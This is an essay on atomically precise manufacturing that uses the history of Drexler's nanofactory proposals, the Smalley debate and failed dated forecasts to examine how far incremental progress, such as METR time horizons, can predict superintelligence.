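# Atomically precise manufacturing as a test case for forecasting AI from incremental progress

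## Atomically precise manufacturing and two ways of forecasting it

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), called "molecular manufacturing" in older texts, is a proposed technology for building large objects out of small molecules. Programmed machines tens to hundreds of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) would guide reactive molecules into exact positions, where they would bond. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the basic idea in a 1981 paper and popularised it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Nobody has built such a system, and there is no scientific consensus on whether anybody can.

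Forecasts of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) go back about four decades. Some forecasters worked from calculations about the finished machines. Others looked at what laboratories could already do and asked how many steps remained. AI forecasters now reason in much the same two ways, and the early APM forecasts are old enough to check.

### What a nanofactory would do

The mature form of APM is the nanofactory, a programmable machine the size of a desktop appliance or larger. Drexler described one in an interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). The machine would take in cheap, simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, large arrays of tiny devices would bind these molecules, move them with motors and gears, and bring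 them together in a fixed order. Somewhat larger devices would join the resulting blocks into components, and so on up to a product a person could pick up. A data file would specify the product, as with a 3D printer.

The chemistry behind this is mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chosen bonds by mechanically positioning the parts that react. Ordinary chemists mix molecules in a liquid, where they meet at random. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler gave an example of a task this method handles poorly. Suppose a chemist wants to replace one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a lumpy molecule, the one five up and three across from a certain bump. Stirring in another chemical will seldom work, because small molecules seldom react at only one chosen place on a large one. A machine could make the replacement by gripping the large molecule and bringing the small one to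 the right spot. It could also push the molecules together, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe as supplying energy through physical force when a reaction would not otherwise happen.

The 1986 book described "assemblers", nanoscale machines that would bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern, and most early forecasts concern this device. The idea of one tiny machine that can make anything later caused problems, including a public dispute between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, although Drexler had written in the same book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. In the 2015 description, the small devices are specialised parts of a factory, each suited to particular molecules, and only the factory as a whole is general-purpose.

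Almost nothing sold as nanotechnology today is APM. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, defines the field by size, at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Carbon nanotubes and many coatings meet that definition. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) points out that irregular particles containing tens of millions of atoms can too. Computer chips also have nanoscale features, but manufacturers make them by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, which is not exact to the atom. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) excludes even DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes, because it does not allow programmable manufacture of large objects.

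The 2015 US federal budget gave the Initiative more than $1.5 billion, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort toward APM. A forecaster who tracked nanotechnology by its funding would have seen a thriving field but learned very little about how close anyone was to building a nanofactory.

### Why people expected abundance and new weapons

The case for abundance is that production would cost less. Drexler and Dennis Pamlin, a sustainability researcher, estimated each input to production as a fraction of its usual level. They put materials below a tenth, since strong, light products would need less matter and could use common substances such as carbon dioxide, nitrogen and water. They put labour, land and machinery each below a hundredth, and energy at about the same level as usual.

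Much of this depends on the machinery figure. Nanofactories would be expensive to make with today's tools, and they become cheap only because one nanofactory could make the parts for another. Drexler estimated that making a metre-scale machine would take about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. If that is right, the equipment can multiply very fast, and cheap solar cells, water filters, medicines and computers follow. Otherwise, APM might still be a remarkable laboratory technique, but it would not transform the economy.

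The same properties worried people, because a machine that can use abundant materials to make nearly everything modern industry makes can also make weapons, and more machines that make weapons. It would also shorten the cycle of design, prototyping and testing. Open Philanthropy guessed that new kinds of drones and uranium centrifuges would be among the most concerning products. Small groups might get arsenals that only states can now afford. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, raised the possibility of an arms race, or of one country using force to stop another from getting advanced APM. Drexler was also worried. In notes from an earlier GiveWell interview (2014), he expected both an extraordinary range of benefits and "new and powerful weapons". The better-known fear of "grey goo", runaway machines that consume the Earth to copy themselves, is a separate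 scenario, and Drexler thought it could not happen by accident.

### Three grades of APM

"APM" can refer to quite different levels of ability, and a vocabulary from later work on nanotechnology strategy helps to keep them apart.

*Core APM* is a system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. The ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell, is a natural example. It makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order encoded in a strand of RNA.

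*Complex APM* also requires very stiff parts and an intricate system that works in a vacuum, with each device performing many operations per second. Progressively larger assembly systems take over from small ones, so products can range from nanometres to metres. The machines and products need only be mostly precise.

*Consequential APM* is complex APM that can make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product in three days or less. The hopes for abundance and fears about weapons concern this kind of APM.

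The ribosome shows that core APM is possible but gives much weaker support to the other two. It works in water and adds each new unit to the end of a chain, which then folds into something soft. Drexler was open about this in 1986. He argued that protein machines prove that molecular machines can work and can follow a program, then inferred that engineers could combine such functions in tougher materials. The inference may be right, but cells contain no examples of such machines made from tougher materials.

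Some writers use the name more loosely. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's roadmap *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) counts both ribosomes and microscopes that rearrange atoms on a crystal as APM. By that definition APM has existed for a long time, so two people could agree on every laboratory result and still disagree about whether APM has arrived. Below, "APM" without a qualifier means the proposed technology for making large products.

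### The hard path and the soft path

The hard path begins with scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip over a solid surface, close enough to detect single atoms. The tip can also move atoms, and IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name in individual atoms. The proposal is to use the tip as a construction tool. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute listed what that would take: tips with the same atomic structure every time, tips that capture and release building blocks in a known position, and control of movement to better than 0.1 nanometres along at least three axes. The list also includes arrays of small probes working in parallel. A probe instrument weighs a tenth of a gram or more, while a carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²³ grams, so a single tip placing atoms one by one would take far too long to build anything visible. Among the people Open Philanthropy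 interviewed, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was the one more enthusiastic about this route.

The soft path begins with biological molecules, which assemble themselves. DNA strands and protein chains fold and stick together in water according to their sequence, so a designer who understands the folding can choose a sequence that thermal motion will assemble into a complicated object. Drexler's original paper, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), took this route. It argued that the ability to design proteins would make it possible to build molecular machinery, which could then position reactive groups with atomic precision. Five years later, Drexler wrote that just as people used hands of flesh to make tongs of steel, engineers would use protein machines to build machines from tougher materials.

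By 2015 Drexler had a more specific plan. It starts with a kind of 3D printer that is made of biomolecules and works in solution. Stepper motors controlled by light signals would move its head in increments of about a nanometre. The head would strip protective chemical groups from chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach only at those sites. Such a printer would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, because heat keeps its parts jiggling, but it could build stiffer and more capable devices, which could then build better ones. Drexler advised keeping the liquid for as long as possible, because it delivers and turns molecules without any machinery. An intermediate machine might control where a molecule sits and leave its orientation to random motion. Machinery would take over all the transport only late in the sequence, so that dry nanofactories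 could work with hard materials such as diamond.

Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler had not written extensively about this change from wet to dry. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought the soft path was more promising, but found it completely unclear how anyone would make the change from soft machines to hard ones. He could not rule out that it was possible. If his doubt is justified, decades of excellent work on DNA and protein might not bring a nanofactory any closer.

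### Staged-development and end-state forecasts

A *staged-development forecast* predicts when an outcome will arrive from progress through earlier steps. These steps are *intermediate technologies*, capabilities that fall short of the goal but seem to lie on the way to it, such as DNA origami or moving single atoms. The 2007 roadmap provides material for such forecasts by sorting development into three "horizons", from present tools, through artificial molecular machines in solvents, to scalable systems that work without solvents. Paul Burrows of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in an article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology roadmap for atomically-precise manufacturing*, said the roadmap suggests incremental steps across a "vision gap" between present abilities and large-scale APM.

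An *end-state forecast* starts from a description of the finished technology and reasons back, either to a date or to what people should do now. This approach is appealing for APM because the finished machines may be easier to analyse than the first steps towards them. Drexler thought that, compared with soft machines, which are hard to design and fairly simple to make, machines of stiff material are simple to design, although nobody can yet make them. So an engineer might calculate quite a lot about a nanofactory without knowing how to build one.

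*Engines of Creation* contains both kinds of reasoning. Drexler wrote that on the path to assemblers "each step will bring the next in reach", and he expected the results to sweep the world within ten to fifty years. Two chapters later he warned that in a race toward the limits of natural law, "the finish line is predictable even if the path and the pace" are not. His example was the space shuttle, which was clearly possible, though predictions of its cost were off by billions of dollars and predictions of its first launch by several years. "Paths, Pioneers, and Progress", a chapter of a 1991 book on the same subject, also describes the timetable as unpredictable and leaves open whether the technology will take ten years, fifty or a hundred.

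An invented example shows how the two kinds of forecast can disagree. Suppose a route to some technology requires five steps. Laboratories have finished four of them in eight years, and the fifth is to build a machine that can build its own successor. A staged forecaster notes that the steps took two years each on average and expects success in two more. But that average is a guide to the remaining time only if the fifth step is the same sort of problem as the others. An end-state forecaster who has studied the finished machine might be confident that it is possible and would change the world, and still think the last step could take fifty years. That forecaster might want safety rules drafted today and would refuse to name a date for the machine's completion.

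The number of steps is also partly a choice. If a forecaster splits the fifth step into six smaller ones, the same project has finished four steps out of ten. At two years per step, the forecast becomes twelve more years, even though nothing has changed in any laboratory.

The list of steps can also include unnecessary ones. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman foresaw that tiny machines could direct chemical synthesis, which would presumably include making DNA. Biochemists later found chemical shortcuts that let them make DNA without such machines. Anyone who thought the machines were a required step would have expected synthetic DNA to arrive later than it did.

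### The same vocabulary for AI

AI forecasting has its own steps and end states. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. An *AI agent* is a system that takes many actions to complete a task, rather than giving a single answer as a simpler system would. For instance, it might write code, run it, read the error message and try again.

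In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR measures what AI agents can do by how long tasks take human experts. An agent's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80 percent version, and it bases both on more than a hundred software tasks. An agent with a four-hour 50 percent horizon has predicted even odds of completing a software task that takes an expert four hours, though the agent may finish in minutes.

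*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, from choosing experiments to writing code and interpreting results. Its role in AI forecasts is roughly that of factories building factories in the case for APM, because in both the product speeds up its own production. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. It is the usual end state in AI forecasts, as the nanofactory is in APM forecasts. Here, an *extreme outcome* means either superintelligence or the nanofactory, along with the catastrophes or gains that people expect from it.

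A rising time horizon is therefore evidence about intermediate steps, and a forecaster who uses it to predict when superintelligence will arrive must make an assumption about the steps that remain. Whether the history of APM should make forecasters more or less willing to make that assumption depends on three questions. Did progress through intermediate technologies predict when APM would arrive? Is AI similar to APM in the ways that determined how accurate those predictions were? And if it is hard to predict the dates of extreme outcomes from measured progress, which AI safety work should come first?

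## What physical calculation shows about an end state, and why it gives no date

An end-state forecast of APM needs a description of the finished machines that is better than a guess. Drexler gets one through *exploratory engineering*, in which he designs a machine that nobody can yet build and uses known physics to work out how well it would perform. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his remark that this resembles conceptual design, the first phase of ordinary engineering, but serves a different purpose. The exploratory engineer wants to learn what later builders could do, rather than to prepare a design for construction.

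The result is a lower bound: if even one design would work, future machines can do at least that well. The designer can therefore be wasteful, with oversized parts and wide safety margins, but a hidden flaw that stops the machine from working at all would leave the bound unsupported.

Drexler's usual example is the rocket. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and used it to argue that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that this was 41 years before a rocket first reached outer space. The equation is

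gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring losses to air and gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start about 13 times as heavy as it finishes. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is above 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore know that liquid fuel would do and gunpowder would not, at a time when nobody had the metalworking to build the vehicle. But the equation contains no calendar. It would have been just as true if the first spaceflight had come in 1920 or 2020.

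Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out, about 19 years before it happened, how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around most of the world. The group admits that it picked these examples because they succeeded, and that a full list of attempts might make the method look much worse.

### The figures in *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992, applies the method to APM. Its claims are narrower than those of *Engines of Creation*, and in the interview notes from Open Philanthropy (2015) Drexler complained that people sometimes take a criticism of one set of claims as a criticism of another. These are some of the capabilities that the book describes, as Open Philanthropy lists them:

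| Capability | Figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nanometres | a carbon–carbon bond is about 0.15 nanometres long |
| Mechanosynthesis | over 10⁶ operations per device per second | |
| Assembling a 1-kilogram object | under 10⁴ seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Doubling a stock of production equipment | under 10⁴ seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Moving parts | about 10⁹ cycles per second | the clock rate of a 1-gigahertz processor |
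| Cooling | about 10⁵ watts from a cubic centimetre | dozens of electric kettles |
| Tensile strength of large components | over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | tens of times that of a strong steel |

The book printed the strength figure in gigapascals, which made it a billion times too high. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that this was a typographical error, but *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) quoted the list with the misprint still in it. Open Philanthropy said it did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the items.

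The speeds follow from the rule that moving parts a million times smaller can cycle a million times as often. Drexler stated this rule in a published exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. A metre-long robot arm that swings once a second could, if shrunk to a thousandth of a millimetre, swing a million times a second with its tip moving no faster than before. Today's probe microscopes are slow because they use large actuators. Mark Friedenbach, commenting on Rintamaki's review, pointed out that a nanoscale arm would not have this problem.

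A rough calculation relates the speed of one device to the time needed to make a kilogram of material. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device adding a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to place them all, so finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Rintamaki puts the assembler design in *Nanosystems* at 4 million atoms, so if the atoms were all carbon, the devices would together weigh less than half a gram. A real factory would also need conveyors, power, cooling and larger machines to join the pieces, but the device speed and the production time are at least consistent with each other.

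### Doubling every 10,000 seconds

If production machinery can build its own weight of new machinery in 10,000 seconds, the stock after *t* seconds is

starting stock × 2^(*t* ÷ 10,000)

At 8.64 doublings a day, one kilogram of machinery would grow to about 400 kilograms after one day. On paper, it could reach a million tonnes, about a billion times its starting mass, after thirty doublings, or 83 hours.

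This assumes all the output goes into more machinery and the machines can make every part of themselves. It also assumes raw materials, power, cooling and floor space keep up, but power would soon run short. Suppose, for illustration, that placing each atom takes one electronvolt, less than a third of the energy in a carbon–carbon bond. A kilogram of machinery would then take 8 megajoules to build. A million tonnes of machinery, doubling every 10,000 seconds, would draw 800 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the electricity the world uses. After three more doublings, the machinery would need more electricity than the world uses now.

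APM could have large economic effects even if Drexler greatly overestimated its speed. At three days per doubling, the slowest rate that still counts as consequential APM, thirty doublings take 90 days. A factory 26 times slower than the one in *Nanosystems* could still transform an economy within a year if its supplies held out. Rintamaki thinks the book's mathematics works well "enough to be interesting", even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than it suggests.

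None of this requires tiny robots that copy themselves. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, called that approach needlessly complex and described a 10-kilogram factory that would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. But a first factory is still required, and the formula gives only the time from one kilogram of working machinery to a billion kilograms, not the time from today's laboratories to that first kilogram.

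### Smalley's fingers

The best-known dispute about APM was over whether mechanosynthesis could work at all. Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon), wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat, because controlling a reaction would require controlling all the atoms nearby, and the ten or so fingers needed, themselves made of atoms, would not fit in the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to whatever held it and would not come off where it was needed. As Freitas and Merkle observed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, both objections are to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication.

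Drexler replied in an open letter that no proposed assembler had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so a machine only has to hold the molecule and bring it to the right place. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted Drexler's example of enzymes and ribosomes, but replied that they work only in water and so cannot build anything that is unstable in water. He added that living things make no steel, copper, aluminium or crystals of silicon. If Drexler's machines needed tools like enzymes, he argued, they could make little beyond the materials found in living things. If they could work without water, Smalley wanted Drexler to explain the new chemistry involved. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and the factory would avoid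 most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were due to react. He calculated that, for suitably chosen reactants, the steps could run at megahertz frequencies with the reliability of switching in a computer.

Smalley's claim about water was the weakest part of his case. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim about water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) gives a counterexample from nature, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in a watery environment.

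Smalley's last letter contained a better objection. He conceded that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it will mostly be the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way and the arm controls only a few directions of motion. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler's condition that the reactants be suitably chosen doesn't answer this objection, because they disagreed about how many suitable reactants exist. Only experiments can settle that, and some from 2025 and 2026 bear on it directly.

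A few reliable reactions that build stiff carbon structures might still be enough for something important, because they could yield many different products, just as a few kinds of brick yield many different buildings. Philip Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. His view may not be far from Drexler's, since *Nanosystems* also discusses only a limited range. None of Open Philanthropy's interviewees suggested that the exchange had settled whether APM is feasible.

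### Heat, sticky surfaces and the living cell

Richard Jones's objections are more about physics than chemistry. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he describes how different conditions are at the scale of a cell's machinery. Heat keeps everything jiggling (Brownian motion), surfaces attract each other strongly, and the viscosity of water makes inertia almost negligible. Cells use design principles that suit these conditions, such as self-assembly and molecules that work by changing shape, and Jones points out that these have no counterpart in ordinary mechanical engineering. He agrees with Drexler that cells prove a sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but doubts that they support one based on gears and conveyor belts.

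A calculation can answer part of this. If a spring of stiffness *k* holds a tool in place, heat makes the tool wander by a typical distance of

√(*k*_B *T* ÷ *k*)

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a soft mounting of 0.1 newtons per metre lets the tool wander by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A mounting a hundred times stiffer cuts this to about 0.02 nanometres, which is good enough to choose between neighbouring atoms. This is why Drexler wants stiff materials. Viscosity, too, stops being a problem in a dry machine that works in a vacuum. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with the concerns about positional uncertainty, mechanosynthesis and error correction in Jones's book, also called *Soft Machines*.

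Surface forces are harder to dismiss with a formula, because they depend on the particular surfaces and on whether the atoms there stay where the designer put them. The answer about stiffness applies only to the finished factory. The early machines of the soft path would work in exactly the conditions Jones describes, so his objection is stronger against that path than against the finished factory.

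### What the National Research Council would not predict

The most formal review came from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Congress had asked it to judge whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. Its committee held a workshop with outside experts in February 2005, and also chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision.

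The committee judged self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices but limited, because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each part has a small chance *p* of going in wrongly, a product with *n* parts is perfect with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a product of 100,000 parts is perfect about 90 percent of the time, but a product of ten million parts is perfect less than once in 20,000 attempts.

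Nanofactories are supposed to escape this through mechanical control, but even at one error in 10¹⁵ operations, a kilogram of carbon placed atom by atom would contain about 50 billion mistakes. The products would have to work despite them, and Drexler did mention redundancy that tolerates failures in his reply to Smalley. The National Research Council wrote that machines for making large objects would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency, wasting almost no energy as heat. It acknowledged that technical arguments for all this existed.

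According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it found too few experiments on the underlying ideas, and it concluded that the attainable reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also noted that questions about what future technology could do in principle fall outside both mainstream science and mainstream engineering. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, an earlier report for the research organisation RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh similarly judged the field too immature for detailed analysis to give a fully credible road map.

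In his 2006 letter, Drexler welcomed the report as a milestone and said that a competent committee had at last examined the evidence. The committee did recommend funding experiments that link to the abstract models, which the Foresight Institute highlighted in its headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. But the committee's conclusion is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the figures, because a lower bound holds only if the design works, and the doubling time depends on speeds and error rates that the committee would not predict.

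Rintamaki's review doesn't fill the gap, because as of May 2024 it did not yet cover the chapters of *Nanosystems* on errors, energy dissipation and mechanosynthesis, which deal with much of what the committee doubted. The calculations seem to make a nanofactory plausible enough to investigate while leaving its performance uncertain.

### Fifteen years

Even if the calculations are right, they give no date, as Drexler acknowledged. On 26 June 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who asked what advances to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the support that biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that this was among the hardest questions in the area. He said he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not the rate of progress of a research programme with a series of challenges to overcome.

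According to Ed Regis's account of the hearing in Reason, *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler told Gore that "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications". Regis writes that Drexler hated making such predictions but had worked out an answer because people always asked. A senator could easily have taken the estimate as another result of Drexler's physics, though by Drexler's own account no calculation could produce it.

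Smalley once said that when scientists call something possible, "they're probably underestimating how long it will take", and that when they call something impossible, they're probably wrong. Drexler quoted this remark in his 2003 open letter for the second point, but the first is also relevant here.

The date depends on things outside the design. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* cites Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which was workable in theory but needed parts more precise than anyone in the nineteenth century could make. Babbage could have checked every gear on paper without learning when machinists would be able to make them. The chapter also describes an advanced chip project at the company TRW in the early 1980s that depended on whether a German firm could cool glass lenses slowly enough. The firm couldn't, and no analysis of the finished chip would have revealed this.

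People who broadly agree about the physics have given timelines that differ by a factor of ten or more. Robin Hanson, an economist, admires *Nanosystems* and expects little in it to be very wrong. His Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler* argues that Drexler's conclusions are consistent with technology growing at its current rate for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits of nanotechnology, and also with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia. Hanson guessed one to three centuries. Drexler and Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed.

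Hanson also thinks Drexler lets the speed of the finished machines influence his view of how suddenly they will arrive. A nanofactory that doubles in hours would be fast once it existed. Hanson notes that jet aircraft can also circle the world quickly, but this hardly meant that the first industrial nation could take over the world.

To get a date, a forecaster has to assume a rate of progress. The National Research Council did this for lithography, the method of making chips with patterns of light. If the smallest feature in large-scale manufacturing kept halving every five years or so, it would reach atomic size in about 40 years, or around 2046. (Eight halvings take 90 nanometres to 0.35.) In 1991, Patrick Arnett of IBM had extended the trend in chip sizes, and his extrapolation reached the atomic scale in about 2020. Both forecasts end at atomic size, but their dates are about 26 years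 apart. The Council added that silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small, so the industry might lose its reason to keep shrinking them.

### Arguments that superintelligence is possible

The in-principle case for superintelligence also gives no date. The human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, much as the ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow a program. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and its nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second at most. A computer can fill a building, and its signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would be surprising if human ability were the limit of what matter can do. But this argument was about as strong in 1956 as it is in 2026, so it gives no basis for expecting superintelligence in any particular decade. It is also less detailed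 than the case for APM, because *Nanosystems* at least offers designs that a critic can check, and there is no comparable design for a brain.

Epoch AI wants more work like Drexler's. It was responding to claims such as Ajeya Cotra's that superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting to invent new technologies. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but it complains that hardly anyone has studied how difficult the other technologies would be. It proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time or resources the work would need.

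The only public example that Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's study of energy production. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double on the scale of weeks. Solar power already works, so the unknowns are mostly quantities. An estimate for a nanofactory would have to include how many reactions researchers must try before they find enough reliable ones, and how many designs will fail for reasons nobody has thought of. These unknowns determine how fast the research would progress, which Drexler told Gore he couldn't calculate. Nobody knows how many attempts the research would take, even if a million AI researchers could make many more of them at once.

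Epoch AI accepts that exploratory engineering is better at finding a plausible route to a technology than at predicting when it will exist, but hopes it can provide bounds. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then smarter ones surely could too. If they probably couldn't, the debate can move to which further abilities would make it possible. Jones is less hopeful, and writes in Soft Machines that if Drexler's designs draw the wrong lessons from biology, it isn't clear that AI will help. Capable AI researchers might at least find out sooner that the designs don't work.

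## Dated forecasts of molecular manufacturing and how they turned out

By December 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory or the kind of assembler Drexler described in 1986. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes APM as being in its early stages, with applications largely confined to specialised fields. Forecasts that named a device and a year that has now passed are therefore easy to score. Many others are harder to score because they were conditional on funding or described a stage of progress too vaguely for any result to contradict them.

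The best-known dates come from end-state forecasts.

### Did Drexler predict assemblers in thirty years?

At least one later writer credits Drexler with predicting in *Engines of Creation* that molecular assemblers would arrive within 30 years, by 2016. The book's discussion of the "assembler breakthrough" gives no such date. Drexler wrote there that assemblers would at some point become "an imminent prospect", with a well-funded programme behind them, and that engineers would start designing products for them in advance.

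The thirty-year figure in the chapter on long life refers to biotechnology. Drexler asked readers to imagine someone aged thirty, who would be only sixty when another thirty years had greatly advanced biotechnology. For nanotechnology, he thought early cell repair machines were likely "within several decades" and warned that "dates must remain mere guesses".

Drexler's 1986 book made a real forecast that the results would sweep the world in ten to fifty years, or between 1996 and 2036. The middle of that range is thirty years, which may be another source of the thirty-year figure. MIT Technology Review summarized the forecast as "a few decades". A firm prediction of 2016 would have failed, but the range has ten years left. The range was also too wide to be much use to a planner in 1986.

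Drexler also mentioned an older forecast. In March 1981, CBS radio news quoted a NASA scientist as saying that engineers would be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years. Drexler agreed that such robots were possible and that only their date was in doubt. No one had built them by 2001, when the twenty years ended.

### Two kinds of caution

In 1992, Drexler gave Senator Gore an estimate of 15 years for large-scale applications of molecular manufacturing, but they had not arrived by 2007. In 1994, he advised people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology to plan conservatively on 20 years, and people worried that a competitor would get it first to plan on 10. Looking back in 2018, James Lewis of the Foresight Institute called this about the clearest statement on timing from the decade after *Engines of Creation*.

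A farmer reasons in the same way when covering the hay in case it rains tomorrow and also storing enough water for a month without rain. The farmer is preparing for both possibilities without predicting either. For the same reason, it would be unfair to count 2004 and 2014 as two failed predictions, even though both years passed without a nanofactory.

### Wired's poll of five experts

In 1995, Wired magazine asked five researchers to predict when five developments would happen. The researchers were the chemist Robert Birge, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, Drexler and Smalley.

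| | Molecular assembler | Nanocomputer | Cell repair | Commercial product | Nanotechnology laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | 2040 | 2030 | 2002 | 1998 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2040 | 2035 | 2000 | 2036 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2010 | 2050 | 2005 | 1995 |
| Smalley | 2000 | 2100 | 2010 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Mean | 2011 | 2041 | 2029 | 2004 | 2009 |

All five predicted dates for an assembler have passed. Smalley's was the earliest, although in 2001 he declared that self-replicating nanobots were impossible. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something much simpler by "assembler" in 1995.

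Ed Regis's article in Reason supports the second explanation. In 1993, Smalley called himself a fan of Drexler and gave Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University. Smalley hoped for a pair of "nanofingers", two carbon nanotubes that would work like chopsticks. Existing microscopes could push atoms around a surface, but Smalley said there was no way to grip something from two sides and pick it up. Someone who thought of an assembler as a good pair of tweezers could reasonably expect one in five years.

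The other columns also suggest that the five had different devices in mind. Drexler put the nanocomputer two years after the assembler, and Hall put both in the same year. Such short gaps make sense if an assembler can build nearly anything, including a tiny computer. Smalley left a hundred years between the two devices and Birge left 35, so their assemblers were probably much less capable. Brenner expected a commercial product 25 years before the assembler, so he can't have meant a product made by an assembler.

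People could take the word "assembler" to mean different machines. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading and does not appear in *Nanosystems*. But a reader who remembered the heading might have pictured a machine that could make anything. If an assembler is any instrument that can place single atoms in chosen positions, IBM had one in 1989. The mean of 2011 may therefore combine dates for several different machines.

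The product and law columns have the same problem. Sunscreens containing nanoparticles would count as a commercial product under a loose definition, but nobody sells anything made by molecular manufacturing. The US Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in 2003, and Open Philanthropy notes that the National Research Council carried out its review under this law. The act supports research but does not regulate assemblers, and no other law does so yet.

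Most of the forecasts in the nanocomputer and cell repair columns are still open. But if these terms mean the machines in Drexler's books, Drexler and Hall were wrong about when nanocomputers would arrive, and Drexler and Smalley were wrong about cell repair.

### Dates that moved

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave one of the clearest dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 and widespread use of manufacturing based on it by the late 2020s. In an endorsement for the 2006 edition of Drexler's book, he wrote that the roadmap to inexpensive molecular assembly of large objects "over the next couple of decades" was now clearly visible.

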